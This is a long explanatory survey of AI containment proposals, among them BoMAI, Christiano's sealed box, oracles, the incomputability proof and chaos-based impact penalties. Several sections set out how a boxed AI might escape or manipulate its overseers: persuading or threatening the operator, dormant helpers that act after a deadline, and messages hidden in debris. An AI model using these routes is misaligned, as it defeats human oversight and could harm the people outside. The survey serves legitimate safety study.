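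The word "probably" is needed because a run of coincidences might make the larger models look better than the true one. If β is small enough for the true model to start with 1,000 times the weight of all the larger models combined, the chance that larger models keep returning as favourites for ever is less than one in 1,000.

However, a small β also penalizes the true model whenever a cruder one needs less memory. If β is 0.01 and the true model needs a million more cells than a crude rival, its starting weight is smaller by a factor of 10^2,000,000. BoMAI's experience has to make up the difference. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes or on what a crude model might lead BoMAI to do in the meantime.

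Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims about this early period. They expect BoMAI to learn very quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also admit that BoMAI would need far too much computing power to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. They hope designers could carry its safety features over to more practical systems.

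### Evidence for the memory assumption

The theorem depends on the assumption that modeling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modeling the room alone. To test something close to this, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement learners. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They compared the width of that network's widest layer with the number of variables that describe the task.

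The larger tasks tended to need wider networks. Balancing a pole on a cart involves 4 variables and took 24 units, while landing a spacecraft involves 8 and took 64 or 128. A two-legged walking robot with 24 variables took 400 units. But a harder version of the same walking task, also with 24 variables, took 1,600, so difficulty seems to matter as well as size. The assumption is also about one environment that contains another, whereas these are ten separate tasks. The authors had found no data on nested environments and do not claim to have settled the matter.

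Some of the criticism concerned models that might get around the memory penalty. Cohen's forum post about the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, lists the objections for which he awarded prizes. David Krueger received $20 for suggesting that a model could reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. BoMAI has to model the operator anyway, and the operator has expectations about the outside world, so a model that used those expectations might need very little extra memory.

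The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants are intelligent enough to predict BoMAI's observations accurately. They could keep doing so, then give a false prediction when it suited them. Cohen and colleagues had written that throughout BoMAI's life, "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious". A commenter replied that this would be misleading if simulated aliens could control BoMAI before the theorem took effect. The commenter argued that designers need a guarantee that covers every episode or a limit on the total harm.

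### Building the room

The theorem also assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is shut. One reader did not trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligent AI, and Cohen responded with a detailed design. An appendix to the 2019 paper describes the design and puts its cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

The operator sits in a glass box. From the inside out, it is surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that pass through the glass. If air enters either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, with the operator inside. The authors consider the operator's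 occupational risk smaller than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. Blocking one particular beam ends the episode, disarms the explosives, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

Unlike Armstrong's room, this one is meant to be a real barrier. It has to hold even if the AI has persuaded the operator to help it, so the precautions guard against what a person could do with only their body and some clothes. Cohen and colleagues regard vibrations as the main difficulty, because something solid has to support the glass box. They suggest damping the vibrations in this support and then adding enough random noise to mask any that remain.

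### What the operator takes away

Even if BoMAI has no plans for the outside world, it may give bad answers. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a mistake. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception fairly harmless and think designers could keep adjusting the system until it worked. For example, the operator could ask for a solution in one episode, and in the next ask for the best argument that it will fail.

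A commenter thought this kind of adjustment was itself dangerous. Suppose there are many ways to manipulate an operator, a few of which would lead to catastrophe. If the designers block each method as they discover it and then try again, they give BoMAI repeated chances to find a catastrophic one. Abandoning the design after the first manipulation would be less risky.

BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward. Since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

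This works only if the operator knows there is something to avoid. *How BoMAI Might fail*, a forum post on the design, describes how BoMAI might discover a very convincing argument that people should do whatever AIs want, and use it to get a high reward from the operator. BoMAI would not care what happened next, but the operator would leave still believing the argument and might spread it to other people. Limiting what BoMAI cares about removes its reason to cause such harm deliberately, but gives it no reason to avoid causing it by accident.

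In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues describe two variants that should make the answers more truthful. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards the agent for helping the operator make accurate predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator gives a probability q that some event will happen, and the agent scores log q if it happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. A forecast of 90 per cent gives the agent about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it does not. Outside the box, such an agent would have a reason to seize power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

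### Waiting out the hour

An AI could also try to get round a deadline by preparing something that acts afterwards. Christiano considered an AI that sends out minions, which hide until the hour is over and then take over the world. The minions would have to leave the box before the shredding at thirty minutes, and then have no predictable effect outside for the other half-hour. He thought this would be quite hard.

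If the AI cares about nothing after the hour, a helper that wakes up at minute sixty-one is worthless to it. An AI whose goal continues past the deadline might well want one, and the penalty would not necessarily stop it. Suppose the penalty weight μ is 10 and a tiny machine lying dormant under the floor gives an R of 0.001. Sending the machine lowers the AI's score by 0.01, so the AI will send it if it expects the later takeover to raise its score by more than that. An easier option for such an AI is to write an answer that persuades people to do the helper's work, because the designers will carry the register out of the box. The delay then protects them only if the register is too small to hold such an answer.

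Much therefore depends on whether the AI's goal ends when its designers think it does. Christiano's protocol and BoMAI both include the time limit in their definitions, but designers who trained an AI on examples could only hope that it had learned the limit. If every training session lasted an hour, an AI that cared only about that hour could behave exactly like one working towards a later goal. BoMAI's designers face the same difficulty with the stored-reward model, in which the operator is in effect a dormant helper who starts the tampering after leaving the room. They solve it by penalising memory, which they can do because BoMAI's models are explicit programs whose starting weights they choose. They would have no such direct control over the goals a trained neural network learned.

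The shredding could also miss something. Christiano suggested combining a random bit with every element of the computer, so that each element ends up as 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever it held before. This erases those elements completely, but a pattern the AI had left in the wall of the box would survive. He also wanted to bring the debris out of the box before the hour ended, so that any message the AI had planted in it would alter the outside world while the penalty still applied.

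BoMAI's computer, by contrast, keeps its records from one episode to the next because BoMAI learns from them. The explosives go off only if the walls are breached. The design guards against messages left for later episodes by making BoMAI indifferent to the rewards in those episodes. There is no comparable protection against leaks through the operator, who leaves the room remembering the conversation each time the door opens.

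## The view that a sealed AI is useless and a useful one is not sealed

BoMAI is useful only if its operator leaves the room knowing an answer, and that answer carries information out. Sceptics think every isolation scheme has this problem, whatever physical barriers or time limits it uses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, one of the online answers that accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that developers could seal an AI in by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. The result would be "safe, but useless", because an AI that cannot affect the world cannot cure cancer or invent anything. If the developers open a channel to use the AI, they lose the safety the concrete gave them.

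Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to get miraculous new technology from it. She will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, since the AI is there to design things that no human could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI then has the use of Alice's arms and legs.

This differs from the more familiar argument that a clever AI would talk its guards into releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could, and Yudkowsky once won a $20 bet by playing the AI in a private chat and persuading the other player to let him out. But even if Alice were immune to persuasion, she could still build something harmful, because she has no way to check the design.

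It is hard to dispute that an AI with no effect on the world is useless. The claim that any useful channel removes the box's protection is weaker, because some useful outputs are easier to check than others. People may be unable to check a blueprint for an unfamiliar machine, but those aiming Armstrong's laser could at least make sure the coordinates did not point it at the Earth. The dilemma is most convincing for the tasks people would most want a superintelligence to do.

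Yudkowsky and Soares now find the debate rather quaint, because AI companies routinely connect their systems to the internet and let them run code. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will isolate their AIs, but it doesn't affect whether isolation could work.

### Chalmers and Yampolskiy on leaks

The dilemma predates the book. In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the *singularity*, a hypothetical runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, he thought the safest place for this to happen was inside a simulated world. He proposed four rules: create the AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (which let people leave the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), provide no input from outside, and go slowly.

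When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, he called the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal. An AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them somehow, and they must at least be able to watch it. As soon as they look, information leaves the simulation and influences what they do next. They presumably also have some way to give the AI access to the real world. An AI that understood human psychology could behave in a way that led them to grant that access, even without talking to them.

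Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well as out. Armstrong instead let the AI in his box know every detail of the setup. Keeping an AI ignorant may make it safer but also makes it much less useful, because an AI that knows nothing about people can hardly cure their diseases. Today's language models could not satisfy Chalmers's rule, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

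Chalmers still thought confinement was worth trying. Simulated worlds might hold early, less capable systems for long enough to study them, and he considered this almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body. A box that will eventually leak can still be worth building if people study the AI before it does.

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while letting people benefit from it. The protocol relies on *safe questions*, which people could answer without the AI's help. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and the AI says which to try first. If exactly one of them works, a correct answer saves a year and a half on average, and a wrong one means the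 cure arrives after six years rather than three. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

This safety makes the AI much less useful. The question is safe because people could manage without the answer, and that requirement excludes almost everything that only a superintelligence could tell them.

In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy considered secure long-term confinement unlikely even with such limits. He hoped the protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. In his survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes an earlier assessment that researchers generally believe confinement is impossible to maintain. It cites Chalmers, who wrote that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also rules out confining a general AI indefinitely,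 but concludes that people could get limited benefits from a contained one if their security were robust enough.

### The proof that no program can check for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tries to prove the pessimistic conclusion mathematically. It treats a superintelligence as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The superintelligence is *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker, Harm(R, D), that can correctly report in finite time, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm anyone.

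The proof that no such checker exists relies on Alan Turing's work on the *halting problem*. In the 1930s, Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The rest of the argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, runs a procedure that harms people.
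3. Running T is harmless in itself, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. Ask the harm checker about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the harm checker does not exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that there are none. HaltHarm would harm people only if the number exists, so the harm checker would have to settle a famous open problem to determine whether HaltHarm is harmful.

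To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any other program, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that the containment problem is *incomputable*, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem concerns a checker that must handle every possible program, and it doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints "yes" and stops is easy to check. Yampolskiy shares the pessimism about containment, but he notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

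Engineers already prove that some software behaves correctly, for example in train scheduling, by restricting the programs and their inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that this approach cannot work for a superintelligence, which would need powerful sensors, a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input to tackle epidemics, poverty or climate change. Their argument repeats the sceptics' dilemma, since it assumes that a restricted AI would not be worth having. Even in a fully general language, people can also prove properties of individual programs.

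The paper's comparison with *busy beavers* illustrates this. Among simple machines of a given size that start with a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks. No general method can identify it for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the best known machine with five internal states left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and the behavior of about forty others was still unknown. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state cases and proved that the record could not be beaten, although the general problem is still undecidable.

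Designers could also err on the side of caution by blocking every program they had failed to prove harmless, which would stop all the harmful programs and many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, people would have to accept a small rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but those errors could all be rejections of safe AIs. Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people use smartphones every day with no proof that an app will not start a nuclear war, though they doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

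Armstrong's one-hour limit also matters. The halting problem is unsolvable because a program may run forever, but nothing in the box runs for longer than an hour. In principle, anyone can find out whether T stops within a fixed number of steps by running it for that many steps. Turing's theorem is therefore not what makes it hard to predict what people would do with the AI's message, though predicting this may still be hopelessly difficult.

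The theorem's most important limit is that it concerns predicting harm, whereas a wall works without predicting anything. A dozen metres of concrete would block harmless messages as well as harmful ones. This would not count as containment under the paper's definition, which requires a control strategy to let harmless actions through. The proof itself depends on isolation. Step 3 holds because T cannot affect anything outside the computer, and the harm checker must simulate the AI without affecting the outside world. Physics and engineering determine whether a real computer can be isolated that well.

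### Cages designed by children

Readers of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* argued about that question in less mathematical terms. One was amazed that anybody thought a lesser intelligence could reliably contain a greater one, which would know ways out that the lesser one could not conceive of. This reader wrote that five-year-olds could not think up a cage that would hold an adult, and that the gap between a human and a powerful AI is much larger.

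One reply accepted the conclusion but rejected the comparison to five-year-olds trying to imprison an adult. The children might suggest throwing the adult down a well or locking him in a jail cell, and either would work. Some of their cages might kill him by accident. The example shows that a prisoner can understand a cage perfectly and still be unable to leave. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the children are using wells and jail cells that adults built, and nobody has a prison built by a superintelligence.

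Another reader replied that some contests are too one-sided for intelligence to matter, and that even a five-year-old can think of a metal box three metres thick. This reader then proposed the spacecraft near Venus. The AI on board starts with some knowledge of the world, but the craft carries no spare fuel and its flight controls are primitive, perhaps even mechanical, which leaves the AI less to exploit.

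The proposal has two versions. In version A, the nuclear weapons destroy the AI after a set time, and nothing comes out. Version B first sends a short message to Earth. Light takes between about two and fourteen minutes to travel between Venus and Earth, depending on the planets' positions. To destroy the AI before any reply could reach it, the weapons would have to explode within about five minutes of the transmission when the planets are closest, and within about twenty-nine minutes when they are farthest apart.

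Version A is about as safe as a box could be, but it produces nothing. The reader who proposed the spacecraft called it "a completely useless AI" and agreed that a useful superintelligence cannot be boxed. People would still need AIs with good goals, or at least obedient or limited ones. Version B could be useful, but the explosion would not stop the bytes already sent. If those bytes were enough to describe a new machine, whoever received them would be in Alice's position.

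### Whether a safe oracle is easier to build

Even if designers could build a secure box, they might still have to do most of the research needed to make an unsealed AI safe. An *oracle*, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, has to understand what people mean. It also needs a goal that favours true and helpful answers over convincing ones. Designers who knew how to give an AI such a goal would already have solved much of the problem of making it safe without a box.

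A participant in the forum discussion *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* argued that no question to a powerful oracle is safe until somebody has verified how it interprets grammar. The discussion also includes an imaginary conversation in which someone asks the oracle what they should ask it, with their own values defining "should". The oracle recommends that very question. The person then asks for the answer to whatever they should have asked, and the oracle replies "42".

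Christiano raised a related difficulty in *The mathematics of reduced impact* when he asked what people could safely do with an AI as limited as the one in his sealed box.

An oracle probably requires less research than this objection suggests. An AI that acts freely needs goals that remain good in situations nobody foresaw. An oracle that proves theorems needs much less, because a simple program can check its proofs. If the oracle misunderstands a question, people may get a useless answer they can throw away, whereas an unsealed AI might act on the misunderstanding before anyone noticed.

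*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* similarly concludes that oracles are "not particularly safe", since people remain vulnerable to traps and manipulation and could come to depend on the oracles, but "strictly safer than general AIs". This is plausible if the comparison is between the same AI confined and unconfined. It may not hold if people who trust the confinement build a more powerful AI than they would otherwise have risked building.

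## Whether chaos erases what the AI did

The box in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* hides what the AI did only if the AI cannot unravel chaos. But chaos also lets small causes have large effects, which Yudkowsky thought would make the AI dangerous.

### The butterfly objection

The *butterfly effect* is the growth of tiny disturbances in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere. *The mathematics of reduced impact* gives the example of a plant in Armstrong's back garden. The plant disturbs the particles around it, and the disturbance soon spreads across the planet. Within eight minutes, about the time light takes to reach the Sun, even the Sun's atoms are in different places than if he had grown another species. Thinking of the wrong name for the plant would also change the atoms' positions.

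In the comments, Yudkowsky applied this to the sealed box. If one transistor fires differently, the effects will spread and grow like those of a sneeze, even if somebody later sterilises the box. An AI penalised heavily for such effects would therefore need enormous power to cancel them. In his example, somebody asks an oracle whether a program ever stops. The oracle answers "yes", reading it makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

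Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, described a related problem. Counting the particles that an action affects is useless as a measure of impact, because every action affects all the particles within reach. Even a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Adding up how far the AI expects all the atoms to move also fails, because if the universe contains just one sufficiently chaotic process, even a sneeze produces a huge expected total. Every plan then scores about equally badly, as happens when the AI compares worlds in full detail.

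### A hurricane that depends on a thousand events

Christiano replied that the penalty compares the AI's probabilities, which tiny disturbances hardly change. The AI would assign practically the same probability to a hurricane however the electrons in its circuits moved. Similarly, something a person does today may affect how a coin lands tomorrow, but the chance of heads is still one half.

He suggested thinking of a hurricane as the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of a million events. The hurricane happens if an odd number of the events happen, and doesn't if the number is even. Changing any one event therefore always causes or prevents the hurricane, which makes this model as sensitive as a system can be.

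Suppose that the AI controls one event and that there are n others, all independent of each other. The AI can predict each of the others with 99 per cent confidence. If n is 1, the AI's choice moves the probability of a hurricane from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, or the other way round, which is a shift of 0.98. Each further event multiplies the shift by 0.98, so that

shift = 0.98ⁿ.

| Other events | Shift in the probability of a hurricane |
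|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000017 |

With 1,000 other events, the AI's choice still always determines whether there is a hurricane, but it changes the probability by only about 2 in a billion. The AI expects to be wrong about ten of the events and has almost no idea whether the number of mistakes is odd or even, so it cannot tell whether its choice causes the hurricane or prevents it.

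Christiano said that one event is informative only when the AI has nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. A reader called wedrifid corrected this to at least some information about every one of the others. If the AI is certain about 999 events, the shift is zero when it has no idea about the last one and 0.2 when it is 60 per cent confident about it. Christiano answered that the shift still shrinks exponentially with the number of events about which the AI is seriously unsure.

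In the model, the shift reaches one half with 1,000 other events only if the AI is wrong about each of them no more than about once in 3,000 times. With a million events, the limit is about once in three million. An AI could therefore become much better at predicting the individual events and still learn almost nothing about the hurricane until it was nearly certain about all of them.

wedrifid had a broader objection too. The "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in somebody's ignorance, whereas the real atmosphere is in a particular state, from which a sneeze may well prevent a hurricane. That is true, but the penalty depends on what the AI believes. Christiano added that the argument would survive even in a deterministic universe. He cited Yao's XOR lemma, a result in computer science. Roughly, if each of many independent answers is somewhat hard for a reasoner with limited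 computing power to predict, the XOR of all of them is almost impossible to predict better than by guessing.

Real hurricanes are not exact XORs, and they are much more likely in some seasons and places than in others. Christiano thought his argument only required hurricanes to be sensitive enough to many uncertain inputs, and he expected any realistic chaotic system to involve astronomical numbers of independent quantum events.

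Armstrong and Levinstein agree that unpredictable effects should count as low impact, even when they turn out to be large. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins by that vote. The breakfast changed the result, but in an election that close, many other trivial things could have changed it too. Armstrong and Levinstein would count only the changes that somebody could have predicted.

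### Different histories and different probabilities

Yudkowsky's objection is about how much two histories end up differing, while Christiano's reply is about how much two sets of probabilities differ. Armstrong's original post had already warned against confusing them. Suppose the AI knows that switching it on will move a hurricane, but has no idea where to. If it estimates the probabilities given X and those given not-X separately, and then subtracts, the difference is close to zero. But if it estimates the difference between the two worlds directly, the result is large, because it knows that the hurricane will be somewhere else.

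Statisticians measure the gap between two sets of probabilities with the *total variation distance*,

D = ½ Σ |P(w | X) − P(w | not-X)|,

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. This is half of Armstrong's penalty for the box, if every world has the same weight. D is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and 1 if no world is possible in both cases.

D also measures how easily somebody could tell whether the AI ran. Suppose X and not-X are equally likely, and an investigator examines the world and guesses which happened. The best possible strategy is right with probability ½ + D/2. If D is 0.1, the best investigator is right only 55 per cent of the time.

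Chaos cannot increase D. Suppose that a year of chaotic weather raised the best success rate from 55 per cent to 70 per cent. An investigator with the earlier data could have simulated the year's weather, guessed in the same way and also been right 70 per cent of the time. So 55 per cent could not have been the best rate at the start. The argument works for any process that follows the same laws in both cases, including a random one.

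*Trace distance* is the equivalent in quantum physics. It measures how well the best possible measurement could distinguish two states, and it also cannot grow as long as both states go through the same physical process. Christiano proposed using it for the world outside the box, but was not very confident about the details. Yudkowsky replied that he could not see how it would save Florida.

The theorem only sets an upper limit. If you could tell from a complete description of every particle that the AI ran, D is already close to 1, and chaos can turn a microscopic difference into one that shows up in the weather. This happens in the XOR model when the AI knows all the other events. Two worlds can therefore look the same on a weather map today and different next month. But the later map can never be better evidence that the AI ran than a complete description of the world today would be.

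### How much evidence survives the explosion

The theorem therefore makes the result depend on how different the two worlds are just after the explosion, including the debris, heat and radiation that have left the box. Armstrong's argument does not include an estimate of this difference.

Many faint traces can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the AI's work raises the temperature at one point outside the box by a hundredth of the usual size of its random fluctuations (the standard deviation). If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, D is about 0.004, and somebody who measures the temperature there has a 50.2 per cent chance of guessing correctly whether the AI ran. With a million independent traces of that size, D is greater than 0.999999, and somebody who measured all of them would almost certainly guess correctly.

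The ceiling also holds only if nothing else comes out of the box. If a fragment of the wall survives and releases information a week later, D can rise outside, because the fragment was not part of the outside world before. Christiano accepted that some information would escape through the insulation and flames of his version of the box, so burning the contents would not be enough. He also needed the chaos outside to make the remaining differences unpredictable.

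### Hidden information

Some imaginary worlds do destroy information. A reader of the 2012 post suggested studying impact in Conway's *Game of Life*, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. A live cell alone on the grid dies at the next step, leaving no trace that it existed. Armstrong liked the example because an AI in such a world could do something useful, and a million steps later the grid could be exactly as it would have been without the AI.

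The fundamental laws do not seem to work like this. In classical mechanics, two different states of an isolated system never turn into the same state, so in principle events can always be run backwards. If D is calculated from a complete description of every particle, it does not fall. Trace distance likewise stays constant in an isolated quantum system, though physicists have long debated whether black holes are an exception. An explosion can spread the evidence over so many particles that nobody could put it back together, but it does not destroy the evidence.

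Christiano's method of shredding a computer, which combines each bit with a random one by XOR, hides information in a similar way. The result is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The result and the random bit each look completely random, but anyone who has both can recover the bit the AI left. In an exploding gas, the evidence also lies in the relationships between huge numbers of particles, each of which looks random on its own.

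This is why the imaginary examiner in *Reduced impact AI* has to work with noisy data. Because of chaos, small errors grow as the examiner traces events back. If, for illustration, the errors doubled with each day traced back, the examiner would need data accurate to about 5,500 decimal places to see what happened in the room fifty years (about 18,260 days) earlier. Armstrong is therefore right that little noise is needed.

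But chaos obscures information only in the things it mixes. A scratch on a Moon rock can last for millions of years, and a flash of light can cross empty space without being scrambled. Chaos also doesn't change totals. Armstrong imagines removing the partition between two gases at different pressures. Afterwards, the average of the two pressures still helps predict how the gas behaves, but the separate pressures do not. Similarly, the antimatter gas might hide what the AI did with its energy, but not the total energy that left the box.

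### What weather forecasts reveal about the limits

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, observes that chaos makes some things impossible to predict reliably for any intelligence that starts with even a little uncertainty. People have tested this most thoroughly with the weather. The usual estimate is that detailed forecasts become useless after about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though it is often credited to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The figure was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. More recent simulations put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

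A superintelligence with much better instruments might get past this limit, depending on how errors grow. If they always double in a day, data a million times more precise would extend a forecast by 20 days, and still more precise data would extend it further. But many meteorologists think smaller errors grow faster, which they call the "real" butterfly effect. Each improvement in the data would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds a week, the next half a week, the next a quarter of a week, and so on, the total never exceeds two weeks, however precise the data become.

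Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model trained on decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting data until the model's forecast matched the weather that had actually followed as closely as possible. This reduced the error after ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of these starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. These forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and were still detectably better than the ordinary ones after 33 days.

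They conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least that long. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because they needed to know the future weather to find the right starting data. Some of the adjustments also seem to have corrected errors in GraphCast itself. When they put the adjusted data into a different learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Nobody has yet found a way to identify such starting data in advance.

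Learned models may also forecast well because they ignore small details. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Its small errors grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size, so it lacked the real butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

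They found the same trade-off in a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models given all the variables at the finest time steps reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than models given only the slow variables at longer intervals.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards, which is close to the task of Armstrong's examiner. One could reconstruct 6.5 days of the past, while a separate model of the same design, trained to run forwards, made useful forecasts for 9.1 days. An ordinary physics simulation fails catastrophically when run backwards, because reversing friction and similar processes makes small errors grow rapidly. The learned backward model avoids this because its training data leave out most of the fast, small-scale motion. But that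 omission would also make it useless for finding out about a paperclip, since any trace the paperclip left would be in the missing details.

A third study, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), compared four newer learned models, which produce many possible forecasts from the same start, with a conventional physics-based system. It ran 50 five-day forecasts with each learned model. In all four, errors spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. The study used only one starting date, and at wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with errors too large to grow much further. The clearest failure at that scale was in the fourth, NeuralGCM, whose errors began more than ten times smaller than those of the physics-based system and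 never reached the same size.

These studies leave it uncertain how far ahead a superintelligence could forecast large-scale weather, but they give little reason to think it could trace the effects of a paperclip for fifty years. Even if errors always doubled in a day and there were no absolute limit on prediction, it would need the same 5,500 decimal places of precision as Armstrong's examiner.

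The evidence is less relevant to the box, where the penalty applies from only an hour after the explosion. Large-scale weather hardly changes in an hour, so the scrambling has to come from the gas. Molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second, and each collision magnifies small differences in direction, so their individual paths become unpredictable almost immediately.

### An AI that can predict more than its designers expect

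Armstrong wanted measurements that were chaotic enough to hide small disturbances but would still respond predictably to large ones. Suppose the company that built the AI is about to publish the results of its first test and then immediately sell shares to the public. The AI might be able to predict how this would affect the Dow Jones index. Armstrong thought the index's volatility, or how much it fluctuates, would be harder to predict. If the AI could predict the effect on volatility anyway, its penalty would rise and it would do nothing.

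This safeguard works only if doing nothing avoids the penalty. Even if the master AI leaves the disciple's file empty, X and not-X still differ in whether the random process produced a 1 or a 0. An AI that could trace the consequences of that one bit through the weather would expect a penalty whatever it did. It might then reduce the penalty by interfering with the world, as Yudkowsky feared. But tracing those consequences would require almost perfect knowledge of everything else that affects the weather.

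Some effects are much easier to predict. An AI can foresee that a researcher will act on its answer without having to model anything chaotic. Yudkowsky argued that a single such predictable effect is enough to revive his objection.

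## Whether the Sun or a black hole would contain the AI's effects

Chaos can hide the evidence of what an AI did, but it doesn't destroy that evidence or stop the AI from sending out more. A reader commenting on *Reduced impact AI* suggested using a black hole or the Sun to contain the AI itself. A few simple calculations can test whether the Sun would work. Black holes are harder to assess because physicists still disagree about what happens to information that falls into them.

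### Falling into the Sun

The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and a machine launched from it starts with that speed. To drop the machine into the Sun, the designers would have to cancel almost all of that speed. The machine would then fall for about 65 days and hit the Sun's surface at just over 600 kilometres per second.

Heat would stop the machine working long before that. After 55 days it would be about 65 million kilometres from the Sun, where sunlight would warm a plain black ball to 150 °C, too hot for most ordinary electronics. At 4 million kilometres, less than three hours before impact, the heat would be enough to melt silicon, and in the last seven minutes, tungsten.

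A heat shield would help the machine last much longer. In December 2024, NASA's Parker Solar Probe passed 6.1 million kilometres above the Sun's surface, and about 11 centimetres of carbon composite kept most of its instruments near room temperature. A machine falling into the Sun would reach the surface six hours after passing that distance.

The "limited time to transmit" is therefore about two months. At a million bits per second, the machine could send about 600 gigabytes in 55 days, and aiming the laser takes only forty bits. Even if the machine stayed off until its last working hour, it could still send 450 megabytes. A very slow transmitter would limit the output better, but that would work just as well without the Sun, and an AI with tools might build a faster one.

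The fall has one advantage, shared with the spacecraft near Venus. If the machine starts less than sixteen minutes before it is destroyed, light doesn't have time to reach the Earth and return, so the AI will never see how anyone reacted to its message.

### What could come back out of the Sun

At 600 kilometres per second, each kilogram of the machine has as much kinetic energy as 45 tonnes of TNT. The gas at the Sun's surface is thin, but at that speed it would crush and vaporise whatever was left. The atoms would then mix with the Sun's 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of matter, so nobody could realistically put the machine back together.

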